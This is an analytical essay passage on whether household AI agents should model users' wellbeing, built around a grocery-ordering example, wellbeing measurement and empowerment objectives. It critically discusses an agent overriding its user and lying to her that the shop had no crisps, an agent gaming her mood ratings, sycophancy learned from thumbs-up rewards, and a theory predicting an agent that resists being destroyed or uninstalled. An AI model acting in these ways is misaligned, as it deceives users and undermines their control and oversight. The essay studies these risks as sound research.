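Suppose the agent has a fairly accurate model of Ana's wellbeing. Whenever she wants something that the model predicts is bad for her, the agent has a reason to go against her wishes, which it would lack if it tracked only her wants. For example, it could leave the crisps out of the order and tell her the shop had none.

John Stuart Mill gave the classic objection in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that people may use force on someone to prevent harm to others, but that the person's "own good, either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant." Part of his reasoning was that people know their own lives better than any outsider. Ana's agent has information about how much salt the crisps contain, but not about how she shares them with her son on Wednesdays while he tells her about school.

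The objection would still have force if the agent knew that too. Ana's diet is hers to decide, and she hasn't decided it if someone else does so for her, however well. If running her own life is part of what makes it go well, as Gabriel holds, then every override makes her life worse in one respect, even when it improves her blood pressure. She also learns less about what suits her if the agent prevents her mistakes.

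The problem is worse with a machine than with an interfering friend. Ana can ignore a friend who disapproves of crisps, but the agent has her bank card and decides what to order. The same model may run in millions of homes, so one company's idea of a healthy life could gradually replace many different ones. A system built to notice people's mistakes can also easily treat their objections as more mistakes, which gives it less reason to ask them, as in the off-switch game.

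An agent that aims to raise someone's wellbeing score could also do so by changing the person. If it gradually removed Ana's taste for long Sunday lunches, she would be easier to satisfy but no better off. Christian (2025), in *Computational Frameworks for Human Care*, takes an extreme case from E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops", in which a machine looks after everyone in small underground rooms and has strong babies killed at birth, on the grounds that they would never be happy there. Christian concludes that care requires accepting people as they are, although he notes that looking after children often means refusing what they ask for.

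Sharma and colleagues accept much of this objection, even though they documented the harm that pleasing users can do. They argue that people have to discover their own values, and that an AI that substitutes its judgement for theirs risks disempowering them, even if its intentions are good. The objection does not challenge step 4, but it counts against inferring step 5 from it.

### Informing, guessing and asking permission

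The mildest reply is that the agent should *inform but not override*. It would mention once that the crisps are salty, then buy them. Mill allowed a little more. He thought one may stop a man from stepping onto an unsafe bridge when there is no time to warn him, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river.

Informing people works well when they lack knowledge but badly when they are tempted, because a tempted Ana already knows what the label says. It also doesn't help with the choices the agent makes for her. When she asks for "bread", the agent has to pick a loaf, and some loaves are much saltier than others. The agent could leave these choices to her only by asking about every item, which would use up the time it was supposed to save. The agent also decides which facts to mention and when, and those decisions alone can greatly influence what she chooses.

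A more ambitious reply is that the agent should do *what Ana would endorse on reflection*, in Anthropic's phrase. This deals better with temptation, and in principle the standard is still her own. In practice the agent has to guess what she would endorse, and she can't check a guess about a hypothetical version of herself. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin warned in *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958) that rulers who claim to serve people's "real" selves can ignore what the actual people want. An agent could likewise defend almost any substitution by claiming that a more thoughtful Ana would have agreed.

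Waiting for Ana's actual verdict is safer but not reliable. In the study by Cheng and colleagues, the flattered participants became more confident that they were right after discussing their own conduct for eight exchanges. If the agent takes part in Ana's reflection, it can influence the verdict that is supposed to justify what it did. Someone who has adapted to having little may also still endorse it after careful reflection.

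The remaining reply is to let the person set the standard. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI systems should actively support human flourishing, but distinguishes guidance that people have consented to from goals imposed by someone else. Some users may want a system that simply follows instructions, while others may authorise one to bring their everyday actions into line with their longer-term goals. If Ana told her agent on Sunday to keep crisps out of the house, it would have her permission to refuse when she later asked it to buy some.

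On Wednesday evening Ana asks for crisps anyway. If the agent gives in immediately, her rule is useless against temptation. If it refuses, it overrides her current wishes, which are the only ones it can ask her about, and she may have a good reason, such as guests. A delay would help. She could cancel the rule at any time, but the cancellation would only take effect the next day. She would have to choose the delay herself, because nobody else could say how far her decision on Sunday should bind her on Wednesday.

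Consent also helps least where step 4 matters most, because people who have stopped wanting better health or free evenings are unlikely to ask a machine to pursue these things for them, and people who enjoy flattery may see no reason to turn it off. Laukkonen and colleagues accept that users must be free to choose a system that doesn't take their flourishing into account. An agent that respects that freedom will sometimes let Ana settle for too little, though it could still occasionally ask her what she would do with a free Thursday.

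## Measuring wellbeing well enough to guide a machine

Even with Ana's permission to look after her wellbeing, an agent needs a way to tell whether her life is getting better. Psychologists and government statisticians have asked people about this for decades, mostly to compare groups or judge policies. Their questions work fairly well for thousands of people at a time, but much less well for guiding everyday decisions for one person, such as what groceries to buy for Ana.

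### Four ways of asking

| Method | Example of a question | How people answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Life satisfaction | "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?" | From 0 to 10 |
| Momentary sampling | "How are you feeling right now?" | On a phone that prompts them several times a day |
| Day reconstruction | "Was this moment pleasant or unpleasant?" | From −3 to +3 for each activity in a diary of the day |
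| Flourishing scale | "I am able to do things that I really want and value in life." | From 0 to 10, with further questions on other parts of a good life |

The momentary question comes from a phone study by Killingsworth and Gilbert (2010). The others come from the OECD's *Core and extended survey modules* (2025), part of its guidelines for national statistical offices. Momentary sampling relies least on memory, but it is expensive and interrupts people all day. Day reconstruction is a compromise in which people divide a day into episodes and recall how they felt in each.

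The OECD's shortest set of questions takes about a minute and covers how satisfied people are with life, how worthwhile they find the things they do, and how much pain they have felt in the past week. The 2013 version also covered how happy, worried and depressed people had felt the day before. The OECD (2025) moved such questions to an optional set in its new guidelines because one day may be unusual, so only a very large sample gives a reliable picture. It considers them unsuitable for surveys of fewer than 2,000 people.

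Another optional question is how satisfied people are with the time they have for things they like doing. This is close to what counts as successful automation in step 1 of the argument, and a company could easily ask its users about it.

The survey advice in the OECD's *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025) matters for agents too. The OECD says nobody should answer for another member of the household, and an agent that estimated Ana's satisfaction from the tone of her messages would be answering for her. The OECD also recommends asking about wellbeing near the start of a survey, because earlier questions about income or work can influence the answers.

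### How much the answers vary

In *Dimensions of Subjective Well-Being*, Kapteyn, Lee and colleagues (2014) asked nearly 4,000 Americans the same questions twice, on average 27 days apart. The correlation between the two answers was 0.74 for a single question about life satisfaction and 0.79 for the average of five. It was 0.57 for how happy people had felt the day before and 0.45 for how anxious. Answers about yesterday should vary more, since people's days differ. Diaries reduce this variation by covering many episodes. In *The reliability of subjective well-being measures*, Krueger and Schkade (2008) interviewed 229 women twice, two weeks apart. The correlation between the two interviews was 0.64 for the balance of good and bad feelings in the women's diaries, slightly higher than the 0.59 for life satisfaction.

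Krueger and Schkade concluded that this is probably good enough for comparing group averages, but it is too imprecise for following one person. Suppose answers to the life-satisfaction question have a standard deviation of 2 points across the population, which is typical. With a correlation of 0.74, one person's answers then vary by about 1 point around their usual level (2 × √0.26). The difference between two answers varies by about 1.4 points, so Ana's score would have to move by nearly 3 points before anyone could be fairly confident that the change was more than ordinary variation.

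Few events have an effect that large. In *The Origins of Happiness* (2018), Clark, Flèche, Layard and colleagues estimated that unemployment lowers life satisfaction by about 0.7 points and that doubling someone's income raises it by less than 0.2. Lok and Dunn found a link between buying time and happiness of a tenth of a standard deviation, which would also be about 0.2 points. A trial would need about 1,600 people in each of two groups to have a four-in-five chance of detecting an effect of that size.

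The choice of question also affects what an agent would do. Kapteyn and colleagues found that people with higher incomes were clearly more satisfied with their lives but did not consistently feel better from day to day. An agent that tried to raise Ana's life satisfaction might therefore give more weight to saving her money than one that tried to improve how she feels from day to day.

### Memory and adaptation

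People's memories of an experience can differ from how it felt at the time. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993), Daniel Kahneman and colleagues had 32 people hold a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial, they held a hand in for 60 seconds and then for 30 more while the water warmed slightly. When they had to choose which trial to repeat, 22 chose the longer one, although it contained all the pain of the shorter one and more. Kahneman explained this with the *peak-end rule*, under which people judge an episode mostly by its most intense moment and its final moment, and largely ignore how long it lasted.

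If Ana rated each week on Sunday evening, the long lunch could outweigh six dull dinners. Daily ratings would give each dinner the same weight as the lunch. Either could be the better guide, since she lives through every dinner but plans from what she remembers.

People also get used to changes. Oswald and Powdthavee (2008), in *Does Happiness Adapt?*, estimated that people who became disabled went on to regain between 30% and 50% of the life satisfaction they had lost. They may have found new ways to live well, or they may have lowered their standard for a 7. Similarly, Ana might rate her life 7 before she got the agent, 8 in its first month and 7 a year later. Her free evenings could still be doing her good, and she might miss them badly if they disappeared.

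### Whether a 7 means the same to everyone

Ana and her neighbour may both answer 7 but feel quite different, because one of them reserves 9 and 10 for occasions like weddings. This hardly matters for Ana's own agent, as long as she uses the scale consistently. It also matters little in a large randomised trial, because each group will have a similar mix of cautious and generous raters.

Even if everyone uses the scale in the same way, the numbers give only the order of people's feelings. The step from 7 to 8 may be larger than the step from 5 to 6. Suppose everyone in one group answers 7, while half of another group answers 5 and half answers 8. The averages are 7 and 6.5, so the first group seems happier. But if an 8 stands for 10 units of happiness, while a 5 and a 7 stand for 5 and 7 units, the second group is happier, with an average of 7.5.

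Bond and Lang (2019), in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, proved that this problem is almost universal. A comparison holds under every relabelling of the scale only if one group has a smaller share of people below every level of happiness. Researchers can't observe those levels, because each answer covers a range, so they usually assume that happiness follows a bell curve in each group. If the curves have different spreads, the group with the wider spread always has more very happy people and more very unhappy ones, so stretching one end of the scale far enough reverses which group has the higher average.

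Bond and Lang checked nine well-known findings, and none met the conditions for a ranking that holds without assumptions about the scale. One concerned whether an American programme that helped families move out of poor neighbourhoods made them happier. Bond and Lang found that the answer depends on whether happiness follows a bell curve or a skewed one.

Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, accept that numerical ratings of feelings have no objective unit, but show that they predict what people do. In records of about 700,000 people in three countries over four decades, a single rating predicted people's later actions better than a combined set of economic and social facts about them. People who gave lower ratings were more likely to leave their jobs, partners and neighbourhoods, and to go to hospital. Workers who rated their job satisfaction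 6 out of 7 had a 10% chance of quitting, according to Scientific American's *How People Rate Pizza, Jobs and Relationships Is Surprisingly Predictive*.

Kaiser and Oswald also found that the relationship was close to a straight line, so each step down the scale raised the chance of leaving by a similar amount. If the steps differed greatly in size, the tendency to leave would have to vary in a way that cancelled out the differences, which would be a strange coincidence. The result makes extreme relabellings implausible, though it doesn't refute Bond and Lang's proof, which is about what is mathematically possible. Milder relabellings remain possible, and Bond and Lang report that a moderately skewed distribution is enough to reverse many results. Findings of large differences between groups are therefore fairly safe, but findings about the small effects a household agent might have are less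 so.

### What trials of AI have found

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tested whether personal advice from an AI makes people better off. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,302 British adults to one of nine versions of a 20-minute conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Participants discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships in eight versions and a hobby in the ninth. Everyone filled in questionnaires on mood, anxiety, sleep and satisfaction before the conversation, straight after it, and two to three weeks later, and the researchers combined the answers into one score.

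Of the people who discussed a problem with the chatbot, 75.6% later said they had followed its advice. The chatbot also made suggestions to people who talked about hobbies, and 59.5% of them said they had followed those. Straight after the conversation, the problem group scored 0.09 lower on wellbeing than the hobby group. By the follow-up, the estimated difference was −0.02 (plausible range −0.07 to 0.04), and wellbeing in both groups had roughly returned to its starting level.

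In half of the trial's advice conversations, GPT-4o had the person's demographic details and questionnaire answers. These people followed the advice slightly more often (77.7% against 73.6%) and scored 0.05 higher at the follow-up than those who received advice without personal details. The personal details seem to have made the advice a little better, but the people who received it still did no better than those who had chatted about hobbies.

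People who followed the advice improved more than people who didn't, but the same was true in the hobby group. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that people who are ready to change something in their lives may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better. The difference is therefore not proof that the advice works, though a company could easily present it that way.

Three weeks is a short time for career advice to have an effect, and a single conversation is unlike using an assistant for years. Every group talked to a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether either kind of conversation was better than none. The participants were also paid volunteers rather than people looking for help, and they self-reported whether they had followed the advice.

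*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a longer trial by researchers from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly varied whether people typed or spoke to it, and whether the conversations were personal, impersonal or on any topic. On average, people were slightly less lonely at the end, but spent less time with others. Those who used the chatbot most were lonelier and more dependent on it.

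News reports focused on the heavy users, but the researchers hadn't assigned people to use the chatbot heavily, and lonely people may talk to a chatbot more. The study also had no group without a chatbot, so the average fall in loneliness could have had other causes.

In December 2025, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, also at the AI Security Institute, reported four-week trials with 3,532 people. They varied how strongly the models sought a relationship with the user. Over the month, people enjoyed the relationship-seeking models less, but they showed more signs of attachment and wanted more AI companionship. A month of use brought no detectable benefit to their mental or social health. A product can therefore become harder to give up without measurably benefiting its users.

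### Scoring the answers instead of the people

Trials like these take months, so some developers score a model's answers instead. The *Flourishing AI Benchmark*, which Hilliard and colleagues published in 2025 with the technology company Gloo, has 1,229 questions about seven areas of life, including relationships, health, money, character and faith. Other language models grade the answers to open-ended questions. The final score is a geometric mean, which a weak area lowers more than it would an ordinary average. A model with 80 in six areas and 30 in the seventh would get about 70 instead of 73. The best of the first 28 models tested scored 72 out of 100.

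*HumaneBench* (2025), from the group Building Humane Technology, tests AI models on 800 situations, such as a teenager asking whether to skip meals to lose weight. Three AI models judge each reply on whether it respects the user's attention, encourages healthy relationships and meets other criteria. The group tested each model with no special instructions, with instructions to put wellbeing first, and with instructions to ignore wellbeing. About two-thirds of the models became actively harmful when told to ignore it. A company that builds a product on a model writes its instructions, so this is useful to know beforehand.

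Both benchmarks depend on somebody's view of a good life. Faith is one of the seven areas in the first, so a model could lose points for advice that would suit a secular household. AI judges make the scoring cheap and consistent, but they may miss the same problems as the models they grade.

Human experts don't settle the matter either, because their judgements differ. For the advice trial, Luettgau and colleagues had clinicians, career coaches and family counsellors rate how harmful pieces of advice were. Agreement among the experts ranged from 0.11 to 0.35, depending on the subject, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

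The larger difficulty is that a good answer may not lead to a better life. The person may be too tired to use wise advice, or it may solve a problem that mattered little. In the advice trial, an automatic check and a later review by the researchers found potential harm in only 0.09% of GPT-4o's messages, and most people followed the advice, yet they ended up no better off than the hobby group. Benchmarks can identify models that give dangerous or manipulative replies, but a high score is weak evidence of how people fare afterwards.

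### Starting with imperfect measures

In The Gradient's *We Need Positive Visions for AI Grounded in Wellbeing*, the AI researcher Joel Lehman and the coach Amanda Ngo argue that developers needn't wait for better theories or instruments. People have always lived good lives without an agreed theory of wellbeing, and there is wide agreement that close relationships, engaging work, personal growth and pleasant experiences help. Without a measure of wellbeing, companies will also keep measuring clicks and time spent instead.

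They propose measuring at four levels. In the example of Ana's food, *capability* is whether the model can recognise which activities she finds meaningful. *Behaviour* includes whether it then leaves those activities to her. *Usage* includes whether people like her use the agent for shopping and still do the cooking they enjoy. *Impact* is whether they feel more able to do what matters to them. Benchmarks can cover the first two levels, but the last two require asking people.

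This arrangement would help developers locate a failure. If an agent passed the behavioural tests but its users felt no freer, the developers would know that they had tested the wrong behaviour or that something outside the product, such as users' working hours, was offsetting the gain.

Lehman and Ngo want to guard against Goodhart's law by using many measures of wellbeing, revising them often, and never optimising directly for any of them. They worry, for example, that a measure that leaves out autonomy could reward a system for making people happy by deciding everything for them.

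They also want developers to train models to support wellbeing, a position that is harder to defend. Training on human feedback needs quick answers, and nobody can wait decades to learn whether a reply improved someone's life. They suggest training with the judgement of counsellors and therapists, and with short-term signs that research has linked to long-term wellbeing, such as the quality of close relationships. But a model rewarded for one of these signs may learn to improve the sign without improving wellbeing. Using several signs at once makes each harder to exploit but doesn't remove the problem.

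### What happens if Ana's mood becomes the target

Suppose the agent asks Ana every evening how good her day was, from 0 to 10, and its developers train it to raise her rating. The first difficulty is *delay*. Crisps raise tonight's rating. Using less salt makes tonight's soup duller but may prevent a stroke in twenty years. Letting her son grate the cheese slows dinner down, and the benefit comes when he can cook. The agent would learn to buy the crisps and grate the cheese itself.

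Another problem is *noise* in her ratings. If they vary as much from day to day as the answers about yesterday's happiness in Kapteyn and colleagues' survey, they have a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting that one menu plan improves her days by 0.2 points, the agent would have to try each of two plans for about 670 days, or more than three and a half years in all. An improvement of a full point, which few menus produce, would take less than two months to detect.

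*Other causes* can mislead the agent even with plenty of data. Ana's Thursday rating, for example, depends mostly on whether her manager calls. Her ratings are highest on Sundays, when her mother visits and they eat stuffed peppers. An agent that looked only at what it had bought might conclude that peppers make her happy and order them for Wednesday. It could test this by varying the menu at random, but that would spoil some Sunday lunches.

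The worst problem is that the agent can influence the rating without improving the day. Suppose half of Ana's days are good and she rates them 7, and the other half are bad and she rates them 5. Her true average is 6. If the agent always asks on good days but skips half of the bad ones, the recorded average rises to 6.33. That is a bigger gain than it could expect from a better menu, and it requires no spending. The agent could also raise her ratings by asking just after dessert or by not mentioning that her son gave his lunch away. If she rated whole weeks, it could exploit the peak-end rule by spending less on dinners from Monday to Saturday and ordering an excellent cake for Sunday evening.

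The agent wouldn't need to intend any of this. Training strengthens whatever behaviour happens to precede high ratings, so an agent could easily learn to skip a question on a bad day. Something similar happened with a simpler signal in GPT-4o. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made the model flatter users excessively. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company wrote that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the part of the training that limited flattery.

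### Evaluating a product and steering it

A company could use the same question to evaluate its agent instead of steering it. The company would give the agent to a random half of several thousand volunteers, and after six months outside researchers would ask all the volunteers how satisfied they were with their lives and with their free time. People could use the answers to judge whether the agent was worth having, but no agent would receive them as a reward.

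Most of the difficulties with Ana's mood rating are smaller in such a trial. Averaging over thousands of people reduces the noise, and random assignment spreads outside influences, such as a manipulative manager or a visiting mother, evenly between the groups. The agent has no control over when or how the researchers ask. Delay remains a problem, since even six months is too short for blood pressure to matter much. People who enjoyed a flattering assistant may also describe their lives as better than they are, so it would help to record some facts, such as how many evenings they spent with friends.

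Evaluation can gradually turn into steering if the company keeps whichever version scores best. Suppose it tests 20 versions on 1,600 people each, and none of them affects life satisfaction. By luck alone, the best will probably score about 0.09 points above the average, nearly half the effect the company hoped to find. Retesting the winner on new people would expose the luck. It wouldn't reveal whether a version raised people's answers without improving their wellbeing, because the new people's answers would rise too. For that, the company would need a different measure in the second test, preferably one it had never used to choose between versions.

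Ana could also evaluate the agent herself. Every few months she could rate how satisfied she is with the time she has for things she likes doing, and keep the ratings where the agent can't read them. With only a single number each time, she could detect only a large change. But she would know things a survey doesn't record, such as that one low rating came in the week her son had flu and another came after the agent started sending her five menus a night to approve.

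## Helping people without a model of their goals

An agent that learns Ana's goals may misread them, and one trained to raise her wellbeing may learn to manipulate the measure. Another approach avoids both problems by giving people more options and letting them choose their own goals. The agent would keep the kitchen stocked and the evening clear, and Ana would decide what to do with them. If this approach works, step 5 of the argument is wrong, because a machine could free people without modelling what they want or what is good for them.

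### The capability approach

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum gave this idea its best-known form. Sen distinguishes what a person does or is, such as being well fed, from her *capability*, the range of things she could do or be if she chose. Someone who is fasting may eat as little as someone who is starving, but only the person fasting could choose to eat more. Sen thinks we should judge how people are doing by what they are able to do. Income is a poor guide to this because people need different amounts to do the same things, and so is satisfaction because people adapt to deprivation, as the widows near Calcutta seem to have done.

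In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Nussbaum listed ten central capabilities, including bodily health, play and control over one's environment. She wants governments to bring everyone up to a minimum level of each, then let people decide whether to use them. Sen declined to fix a list, partly because he thought each society should settle its own through public discussion. Designers of machine agents face the same issue, because an agent can't expand people's options without some standard for which options are worth having.

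### Counting options in bits

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, tried to measure control over the world without any such view. They wanted to spare designers from writing and adjusting a new reward function for every case. Their measure, *empowerment*, is the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to later states of the world:

E = max I(A; S′)

A is the action and S′ is the later state. I(A; S′) is their mutual information, the number of bits of information the action provides about the later state. The maximum is over all ways of assigning probabilities to the available actions. In a deterministic world, the maximum equals the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the person can reach.

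Suppose the agent stocks Ana's kitchen so that she can cook any of eight dinners. Her empowerment over dinner is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. If the agent orders her a ready meal instead, she can have only one dinner, so her empowerment is log₂ 1, or 0 bits.

Unreliable options count for less. If Ana can order either of two meals and the shop always sends the right one, she has 1 bit of empowerment. If the shop sends the wrong one a tenth of the time, she has 0.53 bits, and if it picks at random, she has none. The measure concerns only what she could do, as *Empowerment – an Introduction* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) explains, so all eight dinners count even if she only ever cooks one.

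People seem to like this kind of control. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) cites studies in which people doing a control task associated low empowerment with frustration and performed better when empowerment was high.

### Eight kinds of noodles

A cupboard with eight flavours of instant noodles also scores 3 bits. Ana would much rather have the stocked kitchen, but the formula only counts distinct states, so someone has to decide which differences matter. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) makes this choice explicit with a "sensor", which selects the features of the future that an agent seeks to control. If the sensor recorded only the type of dish, the noodles would score 0 bits.

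Someone also has to decide when to count the possible outcomes. Suppose cooking takes an hour, and a delivered meal gives Ana that hour to spend in any of ten ways. At seven o'clock, the stocked kitchen scores 3 bits and the delivered meal scores 0. By nine o'clock, the delivered meal scores higher because it could have led to ten different evenings (3.3 bits), while the kitchen could have led to eight (3 bits).

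*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that the noodle problem has no upper limit. In its example, a person may have any of four goals. One robot blocks all four but lets her flip seven switches that affect nothing she cares about. She can flip one switch or none at each of three steps, so there are 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. A second robot freezes the switches and lets her reach any of the goals. She can reach one goal at one of the three steps, or reach none, so there are 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 possible histories, or 3.7 bits. An agent that maximised her empowerment would act like the first robot, and adding more switches would widen the gap. The paper discloses that a Claude model drafted it and carried out the derivations, but this example is easy to check by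 hand.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also show that a person's actions can make a difference without helping her. Suppose a shop always sends soup when Ana orders stew, and stew when she orders soup. An observer could work out from each delivery what she had wanted, so a measure based on that information would give the shop the highest score, even though Ana would get the wrong meal every time until she discovered the swap.

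### Assistants trained to empower people

Researchers first built helpers on this principle in simple simulated worlds. In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) trained a helper to increase a person's empowerment in a grid with obstacles. They report that it succeeded every time but performed slightly worse than a helper that inferred the person's goal perfectly. Helpers with flawed goal inference failed more often. They also tested the idea with people playing Lunar Lander, a difficult video game. Empowerment took too long to calculate there, so they used the spread of possible future states as a proxy.

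*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) presents a better way to estimate empowerment. On harder grids, its helper did much better than the 2020 method, which did worse than a helper acting at random.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to language models that complete code as a programmer types. Such assistants often write a long block that starts well and then solves the wrong problem. The researchers trained theirs to write only predictable code and leave the next real decision to the programmer. They cut existing programs at random points, then multiplied the probabilities that a language model gave to each following piece of text until the product fell below a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5 and the probabilities are 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, the product goes from 0.9 to 0.81,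 0.65 and 0.13, so the assistant learns to write three pieces and stop.

Eighteen people then tried this assistant and an untrained one with a cap on the length of its suggestions, for 15 minutes each, without knowing which was which.

| | Trained to empower | Untrained, with a cap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
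| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

Of the participants, 78% said they would enjoy using the trained assistant more. The study's figures imply that each person accepted about 17 of its suggestions and 21 of the other assistant's, so most people preferred the assistant that did less of their work but interrupted them less. In a simulation with a language model as the programmer, the method nearly tripled the success rate compared with conventional training. All the tasks were competitive programming problems, which differ from most real programming work.

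Ellis and colleagues suggest that agents in other settings could take over whatever a person would predictably do. This would work well for Ana's milk and bread. But she also predictably cooks on Sundays, so the agent would take over the task she most wants to keep. Much of what people do predictably at home matters to them, unlike predictable code, which is usually text that nobody enjoys typing.

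### Counting goals instead of states

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose counting the goals a person could reach. Their agent estimates how likely she would be to reach each goal on a long list if she tried, allowing for her habits and mistakes. It doesn't try to find out which goal she has.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive the measure largely from axioms. One is that only the chances of reaching the goals matter, not which goals they are. Another is that adding an unreachable goal changes nothing. They also require that reliable options count for more than unreliable ones, and that scores for unrelated parts of life add up. A person's power is then

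I = log₂ (C₁^ζ + C₂^ζ + …)

where each C is the chance of reaching one goal, reduced slightly for delay, and ζ is a number above 1. They suggest 2. Two dinners that always turn out well then give Ana log₂ (1 + 1) = 1 bit. Four that each turn out well half the time give her log₂ (4 × ¼) = 0 bits.

Unlike empowerment, this measure can fall when a menu gets longer. Suppose Ana is nine times as likely to pick the dinner she wants as any one of the others.

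| Dinners offered | Chance she picks the one she wants | Power | Empowerment if she made no mistakes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 90% | 0.70 bits | 1 bit |
| 4 | 75% | 1.17 bits | 2 bits |
| 8 | 56% | 1.34 bits | 3 bits |
| 16 | 38% | 1.17 bits | 4 bits |
| 64 | 13% | 0 bits | 6 bits |

An agent that maximised her power would offer eight dinners, while one that maximised empowerment would keep adding more.

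When several people are involved, the measure favours those with the least power. At the setting Heitzig and Potham chose in 2025, reducing one person's options from two to one outweighs any gain to one other person who already has at least two. For example, the agent couldn't justify giving Ana a choice of a hundred dinners if that meant her son could no longer choose between pasta and soup.

They have tested the measure in one small experiment. A simulated robot shared a grid with a simulated person whose way was blocked by a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move aside, without any information about where the person wanted to go.

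The noodles are still a problem because the formula treats all the goals on the list alike, so eight noodle flavours on the list would score 3 bits. Heitzig and Potham hope to draw the list from language models, which have learned a lot about what people in general want. But Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that a robot maximising this measure can exploit the choice of list.

The theory also predicts some worrying behaviour. In most versions of a simple model, the robot would let a person pause it but would disable the button that destroys it, because destroying it would permanently remove the options its help gives her. By the same reasoning, Ana's agent might make itself difficult to uninstall. Heitzig and Potham say it is unclear whether such effects are undesirable, since they occur only when they increase people's measured power, but Ana would probably not want them.

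### When more options for one person leave fewer for another

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, simulated an assistant, its user and a bystander on a grid of 25 squares, where boxes could block people's way. They counted it as disempowerment if the bystander's actions influenced what happened next less than they would have with an assistant acting at random. The table shows how often each kind of assistant disempowered the bystander across 100 layouts.

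| What the assistant could do | Trained to empower the user | Trained to infer the user's goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Assistants that inferred the user's goal also disempowered bystanders, so the problem is not specific to empowerment. They did it far more often once they had greater abilities, perhaps because a frozen bystander stayed out of the user's way. Adding the bystander's empowerment to the objective helped the bystander in about half of the affected layouts and made no clear difference in the others, but it significantly reduced the user's success.

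The people in these tests were simple programs, so the percentages don't apply to households. But the same conflict can arise in a home, because space there is also limited. If the agent fills the freezer with ingredients for Ana's eight dinners, it may leave no room for the few things her son can make himself.

### Permissions, cancellation and approval

Simpler safeguards can also substitute for knowing Ana's goals by limiting the mistakes the agent can make. The times in this table are guesses.

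| Safeguard | Example | Ana's time | What it protects | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Narrow permissions | Groceries only, up to 130 euros a week, no fish, only raw ingredients for Sundays | 10 minutes to write and 5 a month to revise, or about 1 a week | Her budget and any other wish she can state as a rule | Wishes she hasn't thought of, and bad choices within the rules |
| Reversible actions | Orders she can cancel until midnight | 2 minutes a week to look at the order | Goals whose neglect she notices in time | Slow effects, such as her son not learning to cook |
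| Approval at set points | One basket to approve every Friday | 5 minutes a week, plus corrections | Goals she can check by looking at a basket | Anything the basket doesn't show, and nearly everything once she stops reading |

A permission can protect a goal even if the agent doesn't know the reasons behind it. If the agent may buy only raw ingredients for Sundays, it doesn't need to know what cooking means to Ana. But the rule has to cover every way of getting around it, including purchases made with store credit, as Benning's bikini was.

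Heitzig and Potham's theory gives a rough guide to how often an agent should ask for confirmation. Suppose Ana makes a slip one time in ten, both when she gives an order and when she confirms it, and each extra step reduces the order's value by 1%. Under their formula, an order is worth 0.891 without confirmation, 0.964 with one confirmation and 0.958 with two, so the agent should ask once. The formula accounts for delay but not for the annoyance of being asked, so an agent that follows it may still ask too often.

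Approving a basket is quick only if the basket is nearly right. Suppose the weekly shop would take Ana an hour, her rules take one minute a week and approval takes five. If corrections take another five minutes, she saves 49 minutes, as much as with the good agent in the earlier example. If the agent doesn't know what her household eats, corrections might take 40 minutes and she would save only 14. The agent could reduce that time by remembering her corrections, but then it would be learning her preferences. The safeguards rely on Ana's own knowledge of her goals, so they take more of her time when the agent knows less.

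Sharma and colleagues suggest that assistants could also check in with users periodically. For example, the agent could ask Ana every few months whether she minds that it has taken over the Wednesday dinners. Looking at a basket would not prompt her to consider this.

### What the agent still has to know

Keeping someone's options open works best in the cases that are hardest for preference learning. For example, an agent that protects Ana's options will keep her Thursday evening free even if she has given up wanting free evenings, and she may find a use for it. The agent doesn't have to decide what would be good for her, so it largely avoids the charge of paternalism.

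Such an agent would stock Ana's kitchen and her neighbour's the same way, so by the test set out at the start, it has no model of Ana's goals. It does need a rough model of which differences matter to people in general. That is much easier to get right than Ana's own ranking of dinners, since almost everyone cares about the difference between soup and pasta, and few people care much about the flavour of instant noodles. A machine can therefore give this kind of help without modelling the individual's goals.

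But choosing the food is much of what Ana wanted to hand over. With a stocked kitchen, she still has to decide what to cook and then cook it every evening. Step 3 applies to machines with discretion, and this agent has little because it leaves the choices to her. The example shows that a machine can help without a detailed model of the person, but not that it can take over a task like "take care of the food" without one.

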